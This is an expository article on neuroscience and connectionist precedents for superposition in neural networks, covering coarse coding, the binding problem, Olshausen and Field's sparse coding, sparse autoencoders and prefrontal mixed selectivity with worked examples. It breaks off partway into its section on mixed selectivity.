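# Neuroscience precedents for superposition: distributed representations, sparse coding and mixed selectivity

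## Distributed representations and the superposition hypothesis

An artificial neural network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. The hypothesis that trained networks do this comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal activity. Similar ideas appeared long before in neuroscience and in connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. The oldest is distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many neurons. Sparse coding, from the 1990s, describes an image as a sum of a few elements from a large set. In mixed selectivity, the activity of a single neuron in the prefrontal cortex depends on several aspects of a task at once.

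A neuron, or unit, is one element of a biological or artificial network and has a single activity level at a time. Artificial networks arrange their neurons in layers. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it, which is also the number of dimensions available to it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is red" or "is written in French". A network would be easiest to interpret if every feature had its own neuron. Some neurons in image classifiers do match single features, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features, and superposition is one possible explanation.

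In the superposition hypothesis, a feature can be a direction instead of a neuron. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the activities of many neurons, and the layer's state is the sum of all active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's value. A layer of 100 neurons can hold at most 100 directions at right angles to each other. With a 101st feature, some directions must overlap, and anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of those that overlap with it, an error called interference.

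### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example needs only one number. Let f₁ and f₂ be two features whose values are never negative, and let a layer of width one store them as

h = f₁ − f₂.

The reading for the first feature is ReLU(h) and the reading for the second is ReLU(−h), where ReLU (the rectified linear unit, a standard component of artificial networks) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The readings are exact when only one feature is active. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and 0. If only f₂ is active, at 0.5, h is −0.5 and the readings are 0 and 0.5. But if both features are active together, at 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the readings are 0.3 and 0, so the first feature reads far too low and the second is missed entirely.

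How much this matters depends on how often both features are active at once. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs, and the readings are exact on the remaining 99.75%. That figure somewhat overstates the code's accuracy, because neither feature is active on most inputs. Among inputs where f₁ is active, 5% of readings are wrong.

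Sharing the dimension is still worthwhile. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), analyzes the same code for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. The expected squared error is 2p², because both readings fail whenever both features are on. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its error is 0.005 rather than 0.05. The ReLU is essential, because without it the best linear formula accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readings account for about 95% at p = 0.05 and approach 100% as p falls.

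The same method works for more features. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that one active feature produces a negative reading for each of the other two, which the ReLU sets to zero. Three features then fit into two dimensions without error if only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

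Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce superposition like this. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. When five features, most of them usually active, had to pass through two dimensions, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, networks of this kind began to represent extra features, first as opposite pairs like the one above and later as triangles and pentagons. Networks without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity. The experiment does not show how much superposition a large model contains, because a large model's features are unknown and researchers have to estimate them, most often with sparse autoencoders, a descendant of sparse coding.

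### Local codes, distributed codes and coarse coding

*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, is the standard early account of the idea. It starts from the most obvious scheme, a local code, which has one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. This account allows for different brain areas to do different things, because the patterns are distributed within a specialised module. Two mental images, for example, are two patterns over the same group of units.

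Hinton and colleagues' main quantitative argument concerns coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a wide range of inputs. In their example, n units, each either on or off, encode the position of a dot in a plane. Each unit switches on when the dot is inside its circular field of radius r. The fields overlap, and their centres are scattered at random. They defined the accuracy of the code as the number of different activity patterns that occur as the dot travels a standard distance in a straight line. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a field, so accuracy is proportional to the number of fields on the dot's path. The centres of those fields lie within r of the line, in a strip whose width is proportional to r, so the number of fields is proportional to n × r.

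In a space of k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, which gives

accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1).

An edge in three-dimensional space, with a position, an orientation and an end point, is a six-dimensional feature. Accuracy grows with the field radius raised to the power k − 1, where k is the number of dimensions, so doubling the radius of every field multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32 without adding units. The chapter calls the idea that wide fields make for sloppy representations "entirely wrong". A local code, with one unit for each small zone, does much worse because its accuracy grows only as the kth root of the number of units, so a million units distinguish just ten steps along each of six dimensions. The advantage of wide fields disappears in one dimension, where the exponent is zero, and Hinton says in his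 teaching slides, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, that coarse coding does not help there.

The gain comes from wider fields making units active more often. A binary unit conveys the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time, while a finely tuned unit that is on for 1% of inputs conveys about 0.08 bits. This also explains the most important limit that Hinton and colleagues placed on coarse coding, which is that it works only when the features present at any one time are sparse. If features are so dense that even finely tuned units would be on half the time, widening the fields makes the encoding worse. When many dots crowd together, each wide field contains several of them, and many different arrangements of dots produce the same pattern. Their rule of thumb was that a field should be about as wide as the distance between dots present together. Coarse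 coding thus improves accuracy about where one thing is but reduces resolution, the ability to separate things that are close.

They described two other limits. Nearby dots activate nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network. This is harmless only where the right response to a dot is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Also, when one coarse representation drives another, the coarseness tends to grow.

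Coarse coding and superposition need sparsity for the same reason, but they differ in which items overlap. In coarse coding, the items that share units are neighbours, and Hinton and colleagues treat the sharing as mostly a benefit. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern change. The gorilla pattern contains many of the same units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. It generalizes this way without being programmed to. Hinton and colleagues call the same effect interference only when the items are unrelated and the task is to keep them apart. In superposition, the overlapping features are typically unrelated, or at least nothing requires them to be similar, so the overlap is mostly harmful.

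One part of the chapter does come close to the modern idea. The link between a word's spelling and its meaning is nearly arbitrary, and a local code with one unit per word looks like the natural way to store it. Hinton and colleagues instead considered a middle layer in which each unit responds to a whole set of words, and supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element becomes active only if all the active units support it. Let each word switch on u units, let each unit serve w words, and let p be the share of words whose meaning contains a given element. The chance that a wrong element slips through is then

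(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

If each element of meaning occurs in 1% of words (p), each word activates 100 units (u) and each unit serves 200 words (w), there are half as many units as words, and the chance of a false element is less than one in a million. If each unit serves 400 words, the chance rises to 16%. If each element occurs in 10% of words instead, an error is practically certain even with 200 words per unit. The chapter therefore already showed that a network can represent more unrelated items than it has units with a negligible risk of error, provided that the elements are sparse. However, this result applies to one word at a time, and representing several at once is harder.

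### The binding problem

Representing several things at once causes a second difficulty, which is easy to confuse with interference. Suppose one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another group encodes its vertical position. Two dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) activate two units in each group, and two dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) activate the same four units. The code represents the right values but not which horizontal position belongs with which vertical position. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem, and Hinton's slides illustrate it with a yellow triangle and a blue circle.

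The problem has a second form that appears even with a single dot. Suppose an output unit should respond at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), but not at the two crossed positions. The unit adds up the weights from the active units and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights for x₁ and y₁ must together exceed the threshold, and so must those for x₂ and y₂. All four weights then sum to more than twice the threshold, so at least one of the crossed pairs must also exceed it, and no choice of weights works. The remedy is to add units for combinations of values. One unit for every combination would bring back the local code and the large number of units it needs, but units for a few useful combinations are often enough.

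The binding problem does not depend on overlapping directions. In the two groups above, every value has its own unit and can be read without error, so removing all interference from a network would leave the problem unsolved. Elhage and colleagues accordingly set binding aside and treated a red triangle beside a blue square as four features present at once.

### Sixteen coloured shapes

By the time interpretability researchers adopted the term "distributed", it already covered codes with little in common. Olah (2023), one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, distinguished these codes in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, using an example that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had published in 1989. The example has sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours, and every neuron is either on or off.

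Four colours and four shapes give 16 coloured shapes. A local code represents them with 16 neurons, one for each. A second code uses 8 neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square". A third uses only 4 neurons and gives each coloured shape its own pattern, since four binary neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Thorpe's labels for these codes ran from "local" to "highly distributed", but Olah argued that the 8-neuron and 4-neuron codes save neurons in different ways. The 8-neuron code uses composition, representing each coloured shape as a combination of independent features. The 4-neuron code uses superposition. Like the local code, it has a separate feature for each coloured shape, but it packs the 16 features into four dimensions.

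The codes differ in what a later neuron can select with a weighted sum and a threshold. With the local code, it can select any set of objects, for instance black circles and white triangles while excluding black triangles and white circles. With the compositional code, it cannot make that selection, for the reason just given for the dots, but it can easily select everything green. The compositional code also needs no new neuron for a new combination of a known colour and a known shape. If the 4-neuron code assigns patterns to objects arbitrarily, a later neuron usually cannot select even everything green.

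Olah also argued, by counting patterns, that the strategies compete. A layer of m binary neurons has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in every combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so there can be as many as 2^m features. Accounts of distributed representations that promise both generalization to new cases and more features than neurons therefore combine advantages that belong to two different codes.

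Mixtures are possible when the number of feature combinations is limited. Twenty binary neurons have 1,048,576 patterns, while a hundred features, of which at most three are ever active together, have only 166,751 combinations. There are therefore enough patterns to give each combination its own, though this doesn't establish that a simple readout can use them. Thorpe's fourth code is a mixture of this kind. The colours share one set of neurons and the shapes share another, so that neurons A and B together mean "green" and D and E together mean "square". Language models plausibly resemble this code, with a very large number of features of which few are active on any one piece of text.

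The 1986 chapter uses "distributed representation" for both composition and superposition. Its patterns for different apes share one part and differ in the rest, which is composition. Its word units, each of which helps represent hundreds of unrelated words, are an example of superposition. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the term mainly meant composition in some influential early works. That seems right for the best-known arguments about generalization, but the chapter's calculations about false meanings concern superposition.

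### Rotation

There is a third sense of "distributed", which Olah called trivial. It matters anyway, because it breaks the link between polysemantic neurons and superposition. Take two neurons that carry one feature each, and rotate the code by 45 degrees:

a₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and a₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features. With f₁ = 0.8 and f₂ = 0.5, the activities are about 0.21 and 0.92, and neither activity alone determines the value of either feature. But (a₁ + a₂)/√2 is exactly 0.8 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2 is exactly 0.5. Because the two directions are still at right angles, we can recover both values, which we could not do with the one-dimensional code. In a wider layer, the same operation can make every neuron take part in every feature. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, such a code is fully distributed but has no superposition, and it is equivalent to the original for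 a later neuron that takes weighted sums.

Counting polysemantic neurons is thus a poor way to measure superposition. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways such neurons can arise without superposition, including rotation and nonlinear representation of features. Neuroscientists have studied nonlinear mixing of task variables in the prefrontal cortex. A better test of superposition is based on the directions themselves. Shi and colleagues require that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the features to a stated accuracy.

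### Several words at once

Psychologists had been debating the "superposition catastrophe", a term from the 1980s for what happens when a network holds several distributed patterns at once by adding them together. Suppose that units 1 and 2 stand for RACHEL, 3 and 4 for MONICA, 1 and 3 for JOEY, and 2 and 4 for a fourth word. RACHEL and MONICA together activate all four units, as do JOEY and the fourth word, so the two pairs can't be distinguished. "Superposition" here means adding patterns, regardless of the number of features, but the resulting problem is still interference.

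Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other and so can hold earlier inputs, to keep words in short-term memory. The training left open whether each unit would respond to one word or many. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the study, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), training on one word at a time produced units that each responded to many words, while training on several words at once produced units that each responded to only one. Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, shows one of these selective units, unit 89 of 200, which responds to "cot". The more words the network had to hold, the more selective units it learned. The psychologists saw this as a reason why some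 neurons in the cortex respond to a single face or object.

The follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), found that whether selective units appeared depended on the size of the vocabulary. The network had 200 hidden units and learned random lists of up to nine words, drawn from a vocabulary chosen from 1,000 possible three-letter words. With a vocabulary of 300 words, selective units appeared, this time for letters. One was on for every word with a K and off for all others, and by a strict criterion 14 of the 30 letters had such a unit. With a vocabulary of only 30 words, the network kept a distributed code and recalled unfamiliar words very poorly. Bowers and colleagues suggested that it had learned to resolve ambiguous blends by guessing familiar words, which works when there are few of them. Removing a selective unit made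 the network fail on only about a quarter of the words containing its letter, and on almost none of the others.

A later thesis from the same university, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), experimentally varied the pressure from the superposition catastrophe and found no increase in highly selective units. Dedicated units are therefore one response to this pressure, but nobody has fully established the conditions under which they emerge.

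It is less doubtful that features that often occur together are bad candidates for opposite directions, because all the error in the two-feature code comes from inputs on which both features are active. Consistent with this, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to place correlated features at right angles, or close together when there was no room for that. They used opposite directions for features that rarely or never occurred together.

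Placing feature directions close together can even help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. They found that interference between correlated features can be constructive, because each active word strengthens the readings of words that usually occur with it. In the random lists used in the memory experiments, one word did not predict the next, which probably accounts for much of the difference. In the one-dimensional example, if f₁ and f₂ nearly always occur together, the code can store h = f₁ + f₂ and read half of h for each. The values 0.8 and 0.5 then come back as 0.65 and 0.65, wrong by 0.15 each, whereas with opposite directions they were wrong by 0.5 each. The drawback is that on the rare input where f₁ occurs alone at 0.8, the code reports 0.4 for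 f₂, which is absent. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, ReLUs still suppressed such false positives.

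## Sparse coding, from natural images to network activations

When features overlap, finding out which ones are active requires separating them. Interpretability researchers mostly do this with a form of sparse coding, which began as a theory of vision. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), respond to light in a small part of the visual field, and most strongly to edges or stripes of a particular orientation and width. The pattern of light that drives a cell is its receptive field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether such receptive fields would arise if V1 represented natural images with as few active cells as possible.

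### An image as a sum of a few elements

Their model treats an image I as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small fixed pictures:

I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ.

The basis functions are the elements of a dictionary. The coefficient aᵢ is the amount of element φᵢ in the current image, and it stands for the activity of one simple cell. Learning minimizes the cost

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

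The first term sums the squared reconstruction error over all pixels. The second is a penalty that is higher when activity is spread across many coefficients than when it is concentrated in a few. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and σ sets the scale of the coefficients. For the function S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²), with similar results.

A two-pixel example shows what the penalty does. The dictionary contains L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = (0.71, 0.71). The image (1, 1) can be described exactly as the sum of L and R, each with coefficient 1, or as D alone with coefficient 1.41. With S = |x| and σ = 1, the penalty is 2λ for the pair and 1.41λ for D, so the model represents the image with D alone.

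Learning alternates between settling the coefficients and adjusting the dictionary. For each image, the dictionary stays fixed while the coefficients follow

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ),

where bᵢ is the match between element i and the image, Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between elements i and j, and S′ is the slope of S. A good match raises a coefficient, active elements that overlap with it lower it, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. In the two-pixel case, L and R each match the image (1, 1) with strength 1. Once D has its coefficient of 1.41, it suppresses each of them by 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which cancels their input. After many images, each element then moves a little in the direction of aᵢ × (I − reconstruction), averaged over those images. The active elements thus absorb part of whatever the reconstruction missed.

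### The 1996 experiment

Olshausen and Field first tested the procedure on artificial images whose components they knew. They built these images from a few random pixels, gratings or overlapping striped patches, and each time the learned dictionary matched the components. They then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. The functions started random, changed after every 100 patches and stabilized after about 400,000 presentations.

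Nearly all of the learned functions were localized (occupying only a small part of the patch), oriented, and bandpass (selective for a limited range of stripe widths). Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Both learned averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bandwidths agree fairly well, but the learned functions are noticeably stubbier than real receptive fields.

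The coefficients became sparser too. Their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell from 4.6 bits with the random functions to 4.0 bits with the learned ones. Their kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, does not produce such functions. It looks for functions at right angles to each other that capture as much variance as possible. The components that Olshausen and Field obtained from natural images were not localized, and most resembled no known receptive field in the cortex. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which don't capture edges. Scrambling the phases of an image's spatial frequencies destroys its edges, yet the components from scrambled images look identical.

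The experiment showed that accurate reconstruction and sparseness are together enough to produce receptive fields like those of simple cells. It did not establish that V1 works this way, and Olshausen and Field noted that several other algorithms based on similar principles might produce the same result. Their model also did not explain some properties of simple cells, such as selectivity for the direction of movement.

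### Was the dictionary overcomplete?

An overcomplete dictionary has more elements than the data have dimensions, and corresponds to a network with more features than neurons. Olshausen and Field counted "meaningful dimensions" rather than pixels, so their 1996 dictionary can count as overcomplete even though it has only 192 functions for 256 pixels. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) likewise compares the number of elements with the effective dimensionality of the input.

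The effective number of dimensions was below 256 because they had filtered the photographs, strongly weakening detail finer than about 200 cycles per picture. If 200 cycles were a sharp limit, the remaining frequencies would make up roughly π × 200² / 512², or 48%, of those that a 512-pixel square can hold. That would leave about 123 dimensions per patch and make the dictionary about 1.6 times overcomplete. But the filter cuts off gradually, and a limit of 256 cycles would leave 201 dimensions, slightly more than the number of functions. The dictionary was therefore modestly overcomplete at best.

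The 1997 paper also made a prediction about real neurons. When elements overlap, the model uses only those needed to represent the image, so a cell's response is not quite a weighted sum of the pixels. In the two-pixel case, R responds to (0, 1) but not to (1, 1), although the right pixel is equally bright in both. Olshausen and Field suggested that this competition between elements could explain weak nonlinearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells.

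### Rarely active neurons and rarely active features

Recordings provide considerable but not conclusive evidence for sparse coding in V1. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports microscopy recordings of many neurons at once in awake macaques. Only about 0.5% of the neurons responded to a given natural image at more than half of their maximum. In *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) found that the model agreed with recordings from cats.

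Other laboratories have reported dense activity in the cortex. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* notes that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse a code has to be. Activity can also look sparse when the same few neurons respond to most images, even though different images do not recruit different neurons. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, found strongly correlated responses of this sort in every macaque data set they examined, including one from V1. Falling sparseness during learning is not decisive evidence against the theory either, because *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* demonstrated it in sparse coding models.

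In all of this work, "sparse" means either that few neurons are active at any one time (population sparseness) or that each neuron is active only rarely (lifetime sparseness). In the superposition hypothesis, the word describes features rather than neurons. The two meanings coincide in the model of V1, where each neuron's activity is the coefficient of one feature. They differ in a network with superposition, so dense neural activity there is not evidence against sparse features. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 3,200 features in random directions, of which 20 are active at once. Only 0.6% of the features are active, but practically all 100 neurons are active because each feature's direction involves practically every neuron.

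### Reversing the model

Interpretability researchers use sparse coding in the opposite direction from neuroscientists, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. The neurons in the model of V1 are the sparse description, whereas the neurons in a network with superposition are the dense data from which researchers have to infer the sparse description.

| | Model of V1 | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
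| Data | Pixels of an image | Activities of a layer's neurons |
| Dictionary elements | Basis functions | Estimated feature directions |
| Sparse coefficients | Activities of neurons | Estimated feature values |
| Inference | Repeated adjustment for each image | Usually one pass through an encoder |

According to Elhage et al., the earliest work on superposition in artificial networks was by Arora et al., who proposed in 2018 that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and used sparse coding to find those vectors. In 2022, Sharkey et al. recovered features from toy models with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns the dictionary and computes the coefficients. In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. applied sparse autoencoders to small language models and found dictionary elements for DNA sequences and legal terms, among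 other things. Researchers later scaled the method up to large commercial models, including GPT-4.

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a layer's activation vector x into coefficients z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from dictionary elements d₁ to dₙ:

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ + c.

Here W contains the encoder's weights, and b and c are learned constants. The standard training objective, as given by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimize the average of

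‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

Apart from the constants, this is the 1996 cost with S = |x| and activations in place of pixels. The important difference is the encoder, which computes the coefficients for every input with one learned function, whereas Olshausen and Field ran a new search for each image. Because of this, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as an amortized approximation to sparse coding.

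The shortcut saves a lot of computation, but it can't always find the right coefficients. With the two-pixel dictionary and a small penalty, sparse coding uses only L for (2, 0), only R for (0, 2) and only D for (1, 1). An encoder unit for D should be off for (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its weighted sum, including the constant, must be zero or negative for both. But (1, 1) is halfway between them, so the sum there is the average of the other two and can't be positive either, which means the unit stays off for (1, 1) whatever its weights.

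*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proved a general version of this limit. An encoder with one linear step and one simple nonlinearity cannot match the best sparse code, even when sparse coding can recover it. The remedy is a more powerful encoder. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report that encoders with additional layers recover the coefficients better.

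### How many features can be recovered?

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a condition for recovery. If at most k of n features are active, a layer can be narrower than n and still allow recovery with high probability, provided that its width is at least of order

k log(n/k).

If 20 of 3,200 features are active, 20 × ln(160) is about 101, so roughly a hundred neurons might be enough, up to a constant factor that the condition does not specify. A linear readout needs more neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features requires a width nearly quadratic in k.

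The condition depends on several assumptions. The number of active features must have a firm upper limit, the feature directions must be suitable (random directions typically are), and the decoder must search for a sparse explanation instead of computing one in a single pass. The decoder must also be given the directions in advance. Klindt and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic for a trained network, where researchers have to learn the dictionary from the same activations they want to explain.

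For a fixed k, the formula allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. But Elhage and colleagues observed that if each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also raises the number active at once. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width. At the sparsity in the example, the limit is about 32 features per neuron, again up to a constant factor, however wide the layer is.

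Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right either. When both features in the one-dimensional code h = f₁ − f₂ are active, a sparse autoencoder attributes the difference to the larger one and misses the other, yet reproduces the activation exactly. A slower search would give the same wrong answer, because that answer is also the sparsest. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sparse autoencoders recover all features when these are so sparse that practically only one is active at a time, but generally not otherwise.

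### Dictionary size and composition

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries simply find more of the same features, in which case the choice would matter little. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 elements on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and inserted elements from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some elements improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others duplicated information already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's elements at once.

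Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the elements of the first. It split an element for "Einstein" into elements for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Large dictionaries thus contain elements that are not basic units.

The two-pixel example shows how the penalty can cause this. If L means "blue" and R means "square", the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with separate elements for colour and shape, but 1.41λ with D, a dedicated element for blue squares. For three colours and three shapes, six elements are enough, but a larger dictionary can lower the penalty by learning all nine combinations. The network may represent the objects by combining colour and shape, while the sparse autoencoder uses something closer to a local code. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

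### Near-random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on artificial activations whose features they knew. As in the earlier example, they used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active features. They also gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and target sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

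This test was demanding because 100 dimensions is close to the compressed-sensing estimate even before multiplying by its constant factor. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the activations contained enough information to find the directions. The other three types failed despite respectable reconstruction scores.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders for a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, with versions whose dictionary elements had to stay near their random starting directions. The restricted versions scored almost as well on the usual tests. In one test, a language model describes an element in words, then uses the description to predict when the element is active. The restricted version scored 0.87 and the trained one 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single element, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing one fact,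 such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

Elements kept "near" their starting directions could still learn a good deal. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. An element that meets this requirement can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start. By comparison, two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

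Completely fixed random elements are a cleaner comparison, and they did worse than trained ones on some measures. In one case they explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained version. They scored at most 0.62 on editing, though they matched the trained version on concept detection in one setting. These results are strong evidence that high scores don't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's features, but weaker evidence that training adds little. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders as such.

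### Concepts that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders also inherit the assumption that each feature is a direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied concepts that vary continuously and lie along curves or surfaces, called manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Moving the activations step by step from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changed the output smoothly, which indicates that the curve affects the model's behaviour.

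A dictionary can represent such a curve with a small group of elements that are all active along its whole length, or with many elements that are each active on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders tend to mix these solutions, with redundant elements and uneven coverage. They compared the elements that cover single stretches to neurons with receptive fields. These elements also resemble Hinton's coarse coding, where position depends on which of several overlapping fields are active.

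This gives a more favourable explanation for some of the failures of sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can divide the same curve differently and produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. Changing a single element can push the activations off the curve, which may be why such interventions often work poorly. But this explanation also means that a single element is often the wrong thing to interpret, and that researchers need to find groups of elements that belong together.

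### What could replace the receptive fields?

Olshausen and Field could compare their result with the receptive fields of simple cells, which physiologists had measured independently of any theory of sparse coding. The obvious counterpart for a language model would be the responses of its neurons, but the sparse autoencoder is trained on those responses, so they cannot provide an independent check. Researchers can use artificial activations, whose features are known, but these may lack the correlations and curves of real ones. They can also test how easily features can be described in words, but this works only if true features are easier to describe than mixtures of them, as Klindt and colleagues assume, and the near-random dictionaries did well on that test.

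Interventions are more informative because they test whether the model's behaviour depends on the features in the dictionary. But the near-random dictionaries also passed an editing test, so a successful edit doesn't show that a particular dictionary is the correct one. The closest equivalent to a measured receptive field is probably a concept whose structure researchers already know, such as the order of the weekdays, combined with an intervention that moves through that structure. So far this works only for concepts that someone has thought to look for, while much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal features nobody expected.

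## Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons

Physiologists could describe a simple cell in V1 by its receptive field. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for planning and flexible behaviour, are harder to describe. One neuron may respond to a certain picture, but only when that picture is the second of two and only during one kind of task. This mixed selectivity closely resembles polysemanticity in artificial networks, but the usual explanation for it is nearly the opposite of superposition.

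### Three kinds of selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, classify neurons by how their activity depends on independent variables, such as which stimulus an animal sees and in which context. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to several, and its activity is a weighted sum of its separate responses to each. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity also responds to several, but no such sum fits its activity. For example, suppose a neuron fires 5 extra spikes per second for one stimulus and 3 extra in one context. If it fires 8 extra when both are present, the mixing is linear. If a neuron fires only when both are present, the mixing is nonlinear. Researchers usually test for nonlinear mixing by checking whether an interaction term between the variables helps predict the neuron's activity.

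Whether a neuron has mixed or pure selectivity depends on which variables the researchers choose. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron has mixed selectivity if these count as two variables, but pure selectivity if the variable is the total amount of praise.

### Two stimuli in two contexts

Whether neurons mix variables linearly or nonlinearly affects how a downstream neuron can use their activity. Let S be 0 for stimulus 1 and 1 for stimulus 2, and let C be 0 for context 1 and 1 for context 2. If one neuron's activity equals S and another's equals C, the four possible activity patterns are the corners of a square. Adding a third neuron that responds to any weighted sum of S and C places these four points in three-dimensional space, but they still lie in one plane.

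Suppose a linear readout should respond to stimulus 1 in context 1 and to stimulus 2 in context 2, but not to the other two combinations. The two patterns it should respond to are at opposite corners of the square, and so are the other two. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, which no linear readout can solve when the patterns form a square, for the same reason as with the dots in the binding problem.

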